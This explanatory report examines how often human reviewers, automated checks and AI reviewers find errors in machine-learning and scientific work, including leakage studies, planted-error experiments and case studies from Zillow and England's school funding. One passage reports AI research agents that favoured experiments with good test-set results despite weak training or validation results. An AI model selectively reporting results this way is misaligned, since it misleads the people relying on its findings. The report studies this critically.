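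Van de Mortel and van Wingen (2025), in *Data leakage in machine learning studies creep into meta-analytic estimates*, re-examined studies that another team had pooled to estimate how well models predict whether treatment for depression will work. They found signs of leakage in at least 20 of the studies that used brain scans (45%) and 5 of those that used clinical information (38%). Excluding these studies lowered the pooled diagnostic odds ratio (1 for a useless test, higher for a better one) from about 12.6 to 7.5 for scans and from 5.1 to 3.7 for clinical information. Scans still predicted better than clinical information, but by a smaller and less certain margin.

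Racz and Csukly found leakage in about 65% of 95 papers on detecting schizophrenia from brainwaves. The median of the best reported accuracies was 97% with leakage and 86% without it. Only two of the 44 studies in the Alzheimer's review met all three of its standards for credible results. Rubachev and colleagues found leaks in 11 of the 100 public test datasets they examined.

These counts all cover scientific papers or research datasets, many of them from medicine, where studies often have few patients and many measurements of each. Companies mostly don't publish their own error rates. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a business can try a model on a small scale before relying on it, and that a small overestimate often matters less to a business than to a scientist. Both points apply less to the lender, because its loans take months to go bad and a difference of half a percentage point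 determines whether the ensemble is financially worthwhile.

Commercial interest can also help a leaky result spread. AI Snake Oil's *Introducing the REFORMS checklist for ML-based science* describes a paper that claimed to predict hit songs with 97% accuracy. News outlets reported that it could transform the music industry before Kapoor and Narayanan found that leakage had invalidated the result. A lender could estimate how often leakage affects its own models by having someone check the date of every input to its last twenty models and retrain each model on a clean split.

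## How many errors human reviewers find

A company can't calculate its reviewers' detection rate from its own records, because those records leave out the errors everybody missed. To measure it, researchers plant known errors in a document, give it to reviewers and count how many they find. Most of these experiments used medical papers, spreadsheets and software, so applying their results to machine learning takes some judgement.

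### Journal reviewers

In an experiment at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, 607 reviewers were asked to assess the same three papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008, *What errors do peer reviewers detect*). On average they found 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. They found about one in five of the minor errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on* (Houghton, 2022).

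Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, where something other than chance influences which treatment a patient gets. More than 60% of those who recommended rejecting a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the other reviewers. Reviewers were particularly likely to miss errors about the context of the study. A reviewer of the lender's ensemble might similarly remember to ask whether the test set was separate, which textbooks cover, but not who fills in the "contact count" field.

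The figures may understate how many errors the reviewers could find. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004), an earlier report on the same trial, points out that some reviewers may have stopped once they had found enough to condemn a paper. A reviewer in another *BMJ* experiment, in which none of 300 reviewers found more than five of eight planted errors, described doing this in a letter to Times Higher Education. The reviewer had listed three fatal flaws and offered to look for more if the journal wanted.

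A journal reviewer who stops after finding one fatal flaw does little harm, because the journal can reject the paper for that flaw alone. A company that wants to use a model will usually fix the errors its reviewers list and then go ahead, leaving any unlisted errors in the model. It should therefore ask its reviewers to keep looking after they find the first serious problem.

Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (*Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, 2015) used a published heart study that already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements that can't both be true. For example, one table reported 18.1% for a group of 200 patients, although each patient is 0.5% of the group. The team asked 260 readers, half of them medical students, to search the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers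 found 4.7% of the discrepancies, typically spending about 20 minutes, and 62% found none.

The rate was very low partly because many readers didn't do what the team had asked. Only 30% later described looking for discrepancies in both of the paper's first two tables, and many had been thinking about its conclusions instead. The best reader found 26 of the 39.

### Spreadsheets and software

Spreadsheet reviewers can see the calculation itself, and their detection rates in experiments are higher. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999), 60 students inspected a spreadsheet with eight planted errors and found 63% of them when working alone.

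*An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction* (Bishop and McDaid, 2008) tested how many of 42 planted errors people corrected in a workbook about payroll and office costs. The 13 professionals, mostly accountants, corrected 72% of the errors, and the 34 accounting and finance students corrected 58%.

| Type of error | Number planted | Corrected by professionals | Corrected by students |
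|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | 26 | 79% | 63% |
| Breach of a company rule | 4 | 85% | 65% |
| Data entry | 8 | 68% | 63% |
| Clerical, such as spelling | 4 | 17% | 11% |

The participants took little interest in clerical errors, which most of the professionals thought irrelevant. In an earlier experiment with nearly the same workbook, the researchers told students that it might contain spelling mistakes, and the students found 66% of the clerical errors. Reviewers seem to find more of what they are told to look for, so asking them to check the date of every input may work better than asking them generally to check the model.

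Professional experience didn't always help. One formula gave a warning when spending passed 7,000, but a note on the sheet listed the limit as 70,000. Only 38% of the professionals corrected the formula, against 58% of the students, although nearly all the professionals had looked at that cell twice. In another cell, 46% of the professionals noticed the error but replaced the formula with another wrong one.

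Bishop and McDaid also recorded which cells each person selected. The number of cells inspected accounted for about 64% of the variation in how many errors people corrected. Reviewers have to open a formula to correct it, but some of this relationship may reflect skill, since more capable reviewers may also be more thorough.

Detection rates for software are lower. In most of the laboratory experiments summarised in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007), individuals found at most 40% of the defects. A column in Communications of the ACM gives two estimates for a single inspector, 26% and 33%. *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), a paper on spreadsheet controls, cites research in which unhurried inspections found errors in 2.0% of lines of code, but hurried ones in only 1.3%.

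A machine-learning project is usually more like software than a small workbook. The professionals in the spreadsheet experiment took an average of 28 minutes, and no one could read a few thousand lines of code as carefully in that time.

### Adding more reviewers

If each reviewer finds a share d of the errors, and the reviewers' chances of finding any particular error are independent, then n reviewers together find

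1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each reviewer detects 30% of the errors, the formula predicts that two reviewers together will find 51% and three will find 66%. Real groups find fewer errors than that. The table compares the formula's predictions with the results of three experiments, including a software experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono that Panko describes.

| Experiment | One person | Three people, predicted | Three people, actual |
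|---|---|---|---|
| Panko, spreadsheet | 63% | 95% | 83% |
| Bishop and McDaid, spreadsheet (students) | 58% | 93% | 81% |
| Johnson and Tjahjono, software | 23% | 54% | 44% |

Bishop and McDaid didn't hold any group meetings. They combined the separate results of every possible trio of students and took the average.

The predictions are too high because some errors are hard for everybody to find. Suppose every data scientist at the lender would miss the same 40% of the project's errors, perhaps because they all misunderstand the same field, and each finds half of the rest. One reviewer still finds 30%, but three find only about 53%, and no number of data scientists could find more than 60%. Adding a loan officer who knows what the field means could uncover more errors than adding a fourth data scientist.

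Reviewers may not need to meet. The groups in Panko's experiment met after their members had inspected the spreadsheet alone, and no group found a new error in its meeting. They only pooled what the members had already found, and one group left out an error that a member had reported. The column in Communications of the ACM likewise cites research in which inspection meetings were neither more nor less effective than separate inspections. The lender would spend less if its reviewers worked separately and one person merged their lists.

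Team inspections in industry typically find 60% to 80% of the errors in a piece of software, according to *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016). Industrial figures can be too high because the errors weren't planted, so the true total is unknown. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites one estimate of 86%, based on a total that includes only the errors found during inspection or later.

### Training, checklists and statisticians

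The *BMJ* trial also tested training. After the first paper, one group of reviewers attended a one-day workshop, another received a self-study package, and a control group got neither. On the second paper, two to three months later, the workshop group found on average 2.96 of the nine major errors, the self-study group 3.14 and the control group 2.13. Training raised the detection rate from about 24% to about 34%.

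The effect had faded by the third paper, several months later, when the trained groups found 3.18 and 3.37 errors and the control group found 2.71. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Schroter and colleagues adjusted for the reviewers' starting scores. Reviewers who dropped out after the first paper had also found fewer errors than those who stayed, so the averages for the later papers probably overstate how many errors the journal's reviewers as a whole would find.

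Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence, examined ten studies of reviewer training and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection. Emails reminding reviewers to use a reporting checklist probably made little or no difference to how completely authors reported their work. Chauvin and colleagues (2019) trained early-career researchers to use a checklist tool, and these reviewers were more likely than journals' usual reviewers to notice inadequate reporting of clinical trials. The comparison can't separate the effects of the tool and the training, and it concerns missing information rather than faulty analysis.

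There is less evidence about specialist reviewers. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* brings together 22 randomised trials, including tests of adding a statistician or a checklist. Only two used manuscripts with planted errors. The other 20 used ordinary submissions with an unknown number of errors, so nobody can calculate a detection rate from them. The case for having a statistician review the lender's model rests mainly on common sense, because someone who has never heard of a paired comparison won't notice that it is missing.

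### Welcome results and familiar work

People find fewer errors in their own work than in other people's. *Sarbanes-Oxley* cites an experiment in which people proofread text 20 minutes after writing it. They found 59% of their own word errors but 76% of the errors others had made.

Reviewers also check less carefully when they like the answer. *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (Ferman and Finamor, 2025) reports an experiment with 1,036 applicants for research jobs at the World Bank. The applicants read about six successful education programmes and then analysed data from an invented programme. The data file used 99 for missing test scores, as its documentation explained. Anyone who treated the 99s as real scores found a clear effect, although the true effect was about zero.

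Ferman and Finamor randomly varied whether this mistake first made the programme look helpful or harmful. Nearly all the applicants expected it to be helpful, and they were almost 20% more likely to notice the mistake when the programme looked harmful. Errors that produce welcome results are therefore more likely to go unnoticed. If the ensemble had raised the lender's default rate to 4.6%, the data scientists would probably have searched for a bug, but they had less reason to doubt a rate of 3.4%. A reviewer who hopes the project succeeds may have the same bias, and can reduce it by choosing the checks before seeing the default rate.

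### From journals to machine-learning projects

No published experiment appears to have planted errors in a machine-learning project and measured how many of them human reviewers find. One of the closest studies, *NoteFlow* (2025), tested a charting tool with 12 data analysts, who had to find the line of code responsible for a planted anomaly in each of two notebooks, which are documents that combine code with its results. The analysts knew that each notebook contained exactly one anomaly, but a reviewer at work doesn't know how many errors a project contains.

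Other research shows that errors get through, but not what share reviewers catch. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) examined 49 papers on predicting software defects and found errors or inconsistencies in 22. Nobody knows how many errors reviewers had already caught. *Data Leakage in Notebooks* (2022), which presents software for detecting leakage, reports that leaks in public notebooks are often tedious or difficult to find by hand.

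Unlike the *BMJ* reviewers, who had only the text of the paper, a colleague at the lender can run the code, look at the raw data and ask the builders what a field means. Journal reviewers rarely do this. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist assessing criticisms of a published paper remarked that a human reviewer wouldn't have opened the raw code to find one of the faults. The Institute for Replication's researchers did open the code, but they spent many days on each paper.

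Giving reviewers more time may not help much by itself. In the heart-study experiment, Cole and colleagues found only a weak correlation (0.22) between the time readers spent and the number of discrepancies they noticed. How reviewers use the time probably matters more, since rebuilding the calculation can expose errors that more reading can't.

The colleague also has disadvantages. People in most of these experiments knew or suspected that there were errors to find, but a colleague who has already reviewed nine sound projects may expect to find nothing in the tenth. A colleague may also share the builders' assumptions, or ask a good question and then accept the answer because it sounds confident.

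It is reasonable to start by assuming that a reviewer who only reads the report will find 30% of the errors. Someone who checks every formula in a small calculation might find 60% or 70% of its errors. Both figures are guesses when applied to machine learning, but a company can measure its own. The lender could plant ten errors in copies of old projects, such as a duplicated month of loans or an input recorded after the decision, and count how many its reviewers find.

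### The schools funding error

In July 2023 England's Department for Education published provisional school funding for 2024–25. Officials had checked that the plan was affordable by multiplying the funding per pupil in each local authority by its forecast number of pupils. Wyman (2023) explains in *Independent review to assess the error* that the forecast still listed Cumbria, which was due to be abolished in April 2023, while the code already used the names of the two authorities that would replace it. The names didn't match, so the calculation left out every pupil in the area, much as the inner join in Square's example dropped the customers who paid nothing.

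The omission understated the cost by £370 million, or 0.62%. The total number of pupils looked plausible because officials expected it to fall. Omissions can be hard for software to spot too. Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers for *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, and all seven that every AI system missed were omissions.

The Department applied its rigorous quality assurance process to the figures it was going to publish, but gave the internal affordability calculation weaker checks. Officials later reran the calculation as a test, but they assumed that the pupil numbers were right, so the test couldn't reveal the mistake. Wyman concluded that the full process would almost certainly have caught the error if officials had applied it to this step. That judgement was made with hindsight, but a simple check of the total number of pupils against a known correct figure would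 have been enough to catch the error.

Officials found the error in September, before schools had received any of the money, according to Schools Week. In October the Department issued new allocations, which cut the average increase per pupil from 2.7% to 1.9%, Tes reported. Headteachers' leaders warned that some schools might have to rethink their budgets.

Wyman recommended more critical checks on input data. For the most important models, Wyman also recommended a different kind of test, such as working backwards from the outputs to see whether they lead to the original inputs. The lender's reviewer could start by comparing the number of loans in the ensemble's data file with the number in the lender's accounts.

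### What a clean review tells a manager

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 projects contain a serious error, and one reviewer finds 30% of these errors and never raises a false alarm. The reviewer stops 30 projects and passes 970, of which 70 still contain a serious error. After a clean review, the chance of a serious error is therefore 70 in 970, or 7.2%, compared with 10% before it. In general, if p is the chance of a serious error before the review and d is the detection rate,

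chance after a clean review = p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

| Who reviews the work | Detection rate | Chance of a serious error after a clean review |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | 10% |
| One reviewer | 30% | 7.2% |
| Three reviewers who all miss the same 40% of errors | 53% | 5.0% |
| Three independent reviewers | 66% | 3.7% |
| A team that finds four errors in five | 80% | 2.2% |

False alarms make a clean review slightly less reassuring. If the single reviewer also reports a serious error in 10% of the 900 sound projects, the reviewer stops 120 projects, but only 30 of them have one. Of the 880 that pass, 70 have a serious error, or 8.0%. Three out of four warnings are wrong, and managers may start to ignore them.

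The detection rate is also an average over many kinds of error. A reviewer who reads the code but never opens the data might find half of the coding mistakes and none of the data errors. The credit committee should therefore ask for a list of what the reviewer checked. For any step not on the list, as with the pupil forecast, the detection rate is zero and the review hasn't reduced the risk.

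## What automated checks and AI reviewers add

Software can take over part of a review. A fixed check is a rule that someone writes in advance, for example that the number of loans in the lender's data file must equal the number in its accounts. It gives the same answer every time, but it finds only the errors its author thought of. Static analysis reads code without running it and traces where data goes, which can reveal some kinds of data leakage. A language-model reviewer, such as GPT or Claude instructed to criticise the work, can raise problems that nobody listed in advance. It can also report problems that don't exist, and a second run may produce a different list.

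### Fixed checks

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) applied fixed checks and an AI reviewer to the same material. One experiment used 74 small scientific calculations, each with a program, a log of its run, a results file and a short report. Dong made a faulty copy of each. In 49 copies, the documents were inconsistent with one another. In the other 25, Dong changed the result by 5% or by a factor of 1,000 and wrote the same wrong figure everywhere.

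The fixed checks traced each number in the report to its source. They flagged all 49 inconsistent copies and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. The AI reviewer flagged 23 of the 25 fabrications, usually by working out the answer from the code, although two of those findings relied on incorrect arithmetic. It also flagged 12 of the 74 sound originals. Dong read those 12 objections and found that eight described real defects in the test material, so four were false alarms.

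In a second experiment, Dong planted faults in 140 small tables of scientific data and left another 140 clean. Fixed checks based on the tables' documentation flagged 92 of the faulty tables and no clean ones. The AI reviewer flagged 65 faulty tables and four clean ones, and the two methods together flagged 112. In one table, the AI reviewer noticed that three atoms whose radii spanned 135 picometres couldn't have an average radius of 1.6. Dong had converted that cell to a different unit. But the AI reviewer missed all 20 tables with duplicated rows, even though each table had only 120 rows. The lender's file has many thousands of rows, so a fixed check is better for finding a month of loans that someone loaded twice.

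### Finding leakage in code

*Data Leakage in Notebooks* describes static analysis that detects three kinds of leakage. The software labels each operation by whether it handles rows separately or combines them. Replacing a missing income with zero handles rows separately, while calculating the average income combines them. If some of the averaged rows later become test cases and the average goes into the training data, the software reports preprocessing leakage. It also reports overlap leakage, where training and test data share rows or copies of them. The third kind is repeated use of one test set, which it reports when no untouched data remain for a final test.

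Leak-detection software processed 94 of 100 sample notebooks, taking about three seconds for each. Of its 41 warnings, 40 were right, and it found 40 of the 59 leaks that researchers had identified in those notebooks (68%). The researchers had at first mislabelled seven of the 100 notebooks. Leaks are hard to see partly because the step that causes them can be far from the line that trains the model. For preprocessing leaks, the average distance was 293 lines. The software also checked more than 100,000 public notebooks and reported leakage in about 30% of them, and in 16% of tutorials.

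*scicode-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) describes a tool that replaces hand-written rules with questions. A large language model wrote 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake in scientific code, and a small model running on a single graphics card answers them for every file. This makes new checks easy to add. Samsonau tested the tool on notebooks that the earlier researchers had labelled by hand.

| Kind of leakage | Share of leaks found (recall) | Share of warnings that were right (precision) |
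|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | 100% | 65% |
| Repeated use of the test set | 18% | 80% |
| Overlap | None | – |

The tool was 97.7% accurate on its own test examples but did worse on code from published scientific papers. A larger AI model judged 62% of its warnings on that code correct, but only 5 of the 21 that the tool had rated critical, a category that includes data leakage. On a further set of papers that Samsonau had held back, 54% of the warnings were correct. A buyer should therefore ask for results on code that the developer didn't write.

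Neither tool is likely to find the lender's "contact count" leak, because code that uses the field looks the same whatever the field means. For this reason, *Data Leakage in Notebooks* excludes such inputs, along with bad splits of time-ordered data. A fixed check could compare each input with a backup from the day of the application, but someone would have to think to write it.

### How many planted errors AI reviewers find

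The most detailed test of AI reviewers so far is *Auditing AI peer reviewers* by Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026). They planted 357 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 15 recent machine learning papers. There were four types of error (citations, numbers, mathematics and general problems such as contradictions) and three levels of severity. A subtle error in numbers might change 47,279 galaxies to 47,269 in a table. A clear one might change 290,000 galaxies to 29,000, and a blatant one might split a whole into parts of 40% and 75%. They made one clean copy of each paper and three copies with up to four errors each.

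Eleven of the twelve systems reviewed every copy, and the other reviewed only the astrophysics papers. Three general models without tools, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, made up six of the systems because each was used with two prompts: a one-sentence request for a referee's report and nearly 6,000 words of instructions. Two more were versions of Claude Code, an agent that can run programs, with the same two prompts. Three were publicly available reviewing tools. The last was the team's own system, Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, runs calculations and opens the cited papers.

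The researchers used a panel of three AI models to judge whether each review had identified each error. One researcher judged 132 of these cases without seeing the panel's answers and agreed with the panel on 127. The team measured false alarms as the share of a reviewer's objections to the clean copies that were clearly wrong. The table gives results for seven of the twelve systems.

| Reviewer | Errors found, astrophysics | Errors found, machine learning | False objections to clean copies (astrophysics, machine learning) |
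|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 76.7% | 2.8%, 4.0% |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 61.3% | 81.1% | 3.4%, 13.0% |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 61.0% | 73.3% | 3.5%, 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, long instructions | 53.3% | 72.2% | 5.2%, 11.5% |
| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 60.5% | 63.9% | 8.7%, 9.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, one sentence | 36.7% | 43.9% | 1.0%, 5.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 11.9% | 11.1% | 7.0%, 3.5% |

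Two small models trained specifically for reviewing found under 3% of the errors in either field, so a buyer can't infer much from the label "AI reviewer".

The systems usually found a larger share of the more severe errors. In the machine-learning papers, the capable systems found on average 22% of subtle citation errors and 52% of blatant ones. General problems were an exception. The systems found 71% of the subtle ones, mostly typing or formatting slips. Clear ones, such as a method that didn't match the results or a claim with no evidence, matter far more to someone about to make a decision, but the systems found only 45% of them.

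Instructions affected what the systems did as well as what they looked for. With the long instructions, Claude Code wrote and ran 21 Python scripts on the astrophysics papers and found 91% of the errors in numbers. With the one-sentence request, it wrote none and found 42%. It could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, and even with the long instructions it found only 27% of the citation errors in astrophysics. Skepthical, which has to open the cited papers, found 47%. The lender should tell an AI reviewer which checks to run and then look at its log to see whether it ran them.

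Short instructions can cause more false alarms. When Zubeldia and colleagues cut the instructions to 471 words, most of the gain in detection remained, but 17% to 27% of the three general models' objections to clean astrophysics papers were false. Dong found that false alarms also depended on the instructions when an AI reviewer checked scientific programs that each carried out one step of a larger problem. When given the whole problem as the task, the reviewer flagged 69% of the correct programs, partly because a single step didn't solve the whole problem. Naming the step as the task reduced this to 36%, but detection also fell from 88% to 73%.

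The best of these detection rates are well above the 30% or so that journal reviewers achieved in the *BMJ* experiment, but the errors planted there were flaws of method, while most of the errors here were wrong numbers, formulas and citations. A planted error also tends to contradict the rest of a sound paper, whereas a builder who misreads a field on the first day repeats the mistake consistently in every table. But developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the totals probably understate what a current system would find.

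In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used a checker based on GPT-5 to look for natural errors in published, peer-reviewed machine-learning papers. In 60 papers where the checker suspected a serious mistake, it listed 316 problems, and the researchers confirmed 263 of them (83%). They judged that 86 of the confirmed mistakes might affect or confuse the findings. The checker found 60% of 90 other errors that the team planted, but nobody knows what share of the natural errors it missed.

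AI reviews are cheap enough to use widely. Skepthical took about 24 minutes and $2.41 per paper, and a general model with the long instructions took about two minutes and $0.55. The time people spend sorting real problems from false alarms costs more than the reviews themselves.

### What people and AI reviewers each miss

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' reviewers and from three AI agents, based on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The study had no full list of the papers' errors, so it can't measure detection rates, but it does show what each kind of reviewer overlooked.

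About 26% of the AI agents' points were ones that no human reviewer had raised, and the scientists judged 82% of those correct. The agents did well at laborious work, such as noticing when observations weren't independent or models had no separate validation data. They also opened the submitted code and found bugs and leakage that weren't evident from the manuscript.

The AI agents also missed many of the points that human reviewers made. All three together raised only 46% of them, and 59% of those that the scientists rated correct, significant and well supported. Part of this gap arose because the study limited each agent to five points per paper, while human reviewers averaged nearly nine. A single AI agent raised about 27% of a human reviewer's points, close to the roughly 26% that another human raised.

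The scientists complained most often that the AI agents didn't know what was normal in a field. One agent criticised a particle-physics paper for leaving out details needed to reproduce the analysis, although the collaboration keeps such material internal. The agents also said things were missing that were in the paper. One said an air-quality study had not dealt with a known bias, but the authors had corrected it with a numbered equation. Between 82% and 86% of the agents' points were correct, compared with 92% for the best human reviewer of each paper. A loan officer could probably dismiss some of an AI reviewer's objections to the ensemble quickly.

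An AI reviewer also needs more than the final report. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah's *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) examined two AI systems that carry out research projects from start to finish, and found that both favoured experiments with good test-set results even when the training or validation results were weak. The team then asked a language model to check projects for flaws such as this one. It was right 51% of the time, close to chance, when it had only the finished paper, and 74% of the time when it also had the logs and code. The lender should therefore give an AI reviewer the record of every training run, including those the builders discarded.

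### Crediting an AI agent in model validation

Banks have begun to build AI agents to validate models. *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services* (Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan, 2025) describes a team of agents at Discover Financial Services that checks a model's documents, rebuilds the model and analyses its results. SR 26-2 does not cover generative or agentic AI, so a bank has to decide for itself how to judge such a tool.

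Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, argues that comparing manual validation with validation by an AI agent gives the agent too much credit. To use an agent, a bank first has to put its records in order and set up automatic tests, and those steps find faults without any AI. Ahmadi Achachlouei proposes two comparisons instead. The bank first compares its manual process with a workflow of fixed tests and no AI. It then adds a single AI task to that workflow and credits the agent only for faults that the fixed tests don't already report.

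Ahmadi Achachlouei built six versions of an invented credit scorecard containing five faults in all. The fixed tests detected three, including a wrong weight that turned a refusal into an approval, but missed the other two. In one of the missed faults, the developer's note described calibration as acceptable, although one group of borrowers had 45 defaults when the model predicted 20.

Ahmadi Achachlouei scored five scripted policies, including "parrot", a short script that repeats what the fixed tests report. It finds three of the five faults, a detection rate of 60%, but it adds nothing to the tests because it finds neither of the two faults they missed.

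| Scripted policy | Faults found | Found beyond the fixed tests | Other failings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal answers | 5 of 5 | 2 of 2 | None |
| Parrot | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Asks for more evidence every time | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | 12 unnecessary actions |
| Reports harmless differences as defects | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | False alarms on 9 of 14 harmless differences |
| Believes the developers | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 | Endorses all three false statements |

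A simple count of faults can't separate the four flawed policies, and it can rise for reasons unrelated to the agent. After Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test that checks calibration within each group of borrowers, the fixed tests reported four faults. The parrot's score rose to four out of five although its script hadn't changed, and it still missed the remaining fault. Under the method, a bank should keep turning an agent's findings into fixed tests like this one and credit the agent once for each discovery.

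An agent that finds nothing new may still save time, for example by drafting explanations of known faults. The method counts this separately, in hours. If the agent costs C to set up, the bank uses it for N validations, each use costs a further c, and staff time costs r per hour, the agent has to save more than

(C / N + c) / r

hours per validation. With a set-up cost of $100,000, a further $100 per use and staff at $150 an hour, this comes to 34 hours for 20 validations and 14 hours for 50. The hours that staff spend checking the agent's output count against the saving.

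Ahmadi Achachlouei evaluated five scripted policies rather than real agents, and also wrote the faults and the scoring rules. The exercise therefore tests the scoring method and provides no evidence that AI helps with validation.

Dong's experiments come closer to such evidence because they included a real AI reviewer alongside fixed checks. The AI reviewer flagged 65 of the 140 faulty tables, including 20 that the fixed checks had missed, and it identified the planted fault in 18 of those 20. Under Ahmadi Achachlouei's rule, it gets credit for 18 of the 48 faults that the fixed checks missed, or 38%. It also gets credit for the 21 fabrications that it identified with sound reasoning, but not for the 49 inconsistent reports, because the fixed checks had flagged them all and the AI reviewer's prompt included those findings.

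### When AI also wrote the work

Suppose the lender's data scientists have an AI model write the ensemble's code and then review it. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that the review isn't independent of the code, because models from one family share their design, training data and training goals. Shared blind spots would then limit the review, as they do when human reviewers all misunderstand the same field.

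Repeated reviews by one model are far from independent. Dong had an AI reviewer read 110 short defective programs that had all passed their visible tests. One reading flagged 11% of them. Eight independent readings should have flagged about 60%, but the reviewer's eight readings together flagged only 30%. They also flagged 16% of a set of correct programs.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, tested whether adding a review by a different model catches more errors than a second review by the same model. The reviewers checked 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, that Claude Opus 4.6 had apparently written and that contained 150 planted errors. Two fresh reviews by Claude Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by GPT-5.4, from another company, found 56.7%. But the mixed pair didn't do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4,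 so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than from mixing models. A cheaper model from a third company did no better than the original model reviewing its own work. Song also had to exclude some records of doubtful origin, and the remaining same-model records lack the raw output needed to confirm them.

Dong's results need similarly careful interpretation. On scientific programs, the model that had written the code found 47 percentage points fewer of the defects than a model from another company did. It also flagged fewer correct programs, so it may simply have been a weaker or more lenient critic. On short programs, a stronger model from the same company as the code-writing model blocked 26 percentage points fewer of the defective programs than the outside model did. When Dong counted every objection instead of only the serious ones, the same-company model flagged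 59% of the defective programs and the outside model 35%, with more false alarms from the same-company model. It had raised more objections but rated fewer of them as serious.

Switching to another supplier won't remove all the shared blind spots. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar mistakes than models from different developers, but that more accurate models also make more similar mistakes. In *Bigger Isn't Always Better* (2026), five models reviewed 150 samples of code, and none of them found anything in 19 of the samples. Combining two models' findings mainly added false alarms. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that the same four kinds of false alarm were the most common in all five models it tested, including requirements that the model had invented. If two AI reviewers agree, the lender shouldn't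 treat that as two independent opinions.

A different method of checking may add more than a different brand of model. In the astrophysics papers, Skepthical and Claude Code with long instructions each found at least 80% of the errors in numbers, but their agreement on which ones was barely above chance. *The Specification as Quality Gate* recommends giving the reviewer a specification from outside the work, and Dong's results lend this some support. Two AI raters judged that the written task left the correct behaviour unclear in 44 of the 57 defective programs that no model from the first three groups flagged. For the ensemble, the lender could supply its written definition of default and a description of every field from the staff who fill it in. If "contact count" came with the note "includes calls from collections", even the model that wrote the code would have a reasonable chance of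 finding the leak.

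## What a review before use cannot establish

Suppose the lender's ensemble never contained the "contact count" leak, and a reviewer completes all ten steps and finds nothing wrong. The 3.4% default rate is then correct for the loans in the test set, but it is only a forecast for next year's loans, whose outcomes aren't known yet. The Federal Reserve accepts that material risk can remain even after rigorous validation. It advises model users to keep measuring a model's performance and to supplement its output with other analysis.

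### Distribution change

A distribution change is a difference between the cases a model was tested on and the cases it is used on. Sometimes only the mix of cases changes. If the lender starts advertising to students, the ensemble's predictions may still be correct for students and everyone else. The reviewer can estimate the effect in advance by reweighting the test set.

A change in how the inputs relate to the outcome is harder to foresee. If mortgage rates rise sharply, people with large mortgages and perfect payment records may start to default, although such people nearly always repaid in the years covered by the ensemble's training data. Reweighting the old loans wouldn't reveal this, because none of them shows the new behaviour.

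A worse economy doesn't necessarily make the ensemble a worse choice. If a recession doubled every default rate, lending with the scorecard would result in 800 defaults a year and lending with the ensemble in 680, so the ensemble would avoid 120 defaults instead of 60. It would lose its advantage only if it became less accurate at ranking applicants. Either way, a lender that used the predicted probabilities to set interest rates would lose money, because it would be charging for half the true risk.

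### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying homes in 2018 through a service called Zillow Offers. It made cash offers to owners, renovated the homes and resold them. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the service.

On an earnings call that day, Zillow Group (2021) said the business had depended on forecasting prices three to six months ahead. Rich Barton, the chief executive, said the company had tested this idea on historical data before it began. It aimed to stay within 2% of breaking even on the homes it sold. In the second quarter of 2021 it made 5.76%, and in the fourth it expected to lose 5% to 7%. Barton said the forecasts had missed in both directions, by much more than the company had thought possible.

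Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold 3,032. Revenue from those sales averaged about $387,000 per home. At that price, the 2% limit is about $7,700 and a 6% loss is about $23,000. Zillow Group (2021) announced that it had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to receive. It forecast a further loss of $240 million to $265 million, mostly on homes it had yet to buy.

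Barton mentioned the pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and an unprecedented rise in prices, but said it would be naive to assume that nothing similar would happen again. The company also had a backlog of homes awaiting renovation, and the longer a home takes to sell, the further ahead the company has to forecast its price.

Investors who sued Zillow put more of the blame on its managers. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington summarised their allegations in *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), an order that let most of the case proceed. The investors allege that Zillow was underestimating price growth and missing its purchasing targets, so in about June 2021 it began adding an average of 4% to 8% to its offers. A later order from the same court, *Jeremy Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc., et al* (2024), describes the increases as up to 7% above the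 algorithm's price and adds that purchases more than doubled in one quarter. The investors also blame the renovation backlog on cuts to contractors' pay. Neither order decided whether these claims were true.

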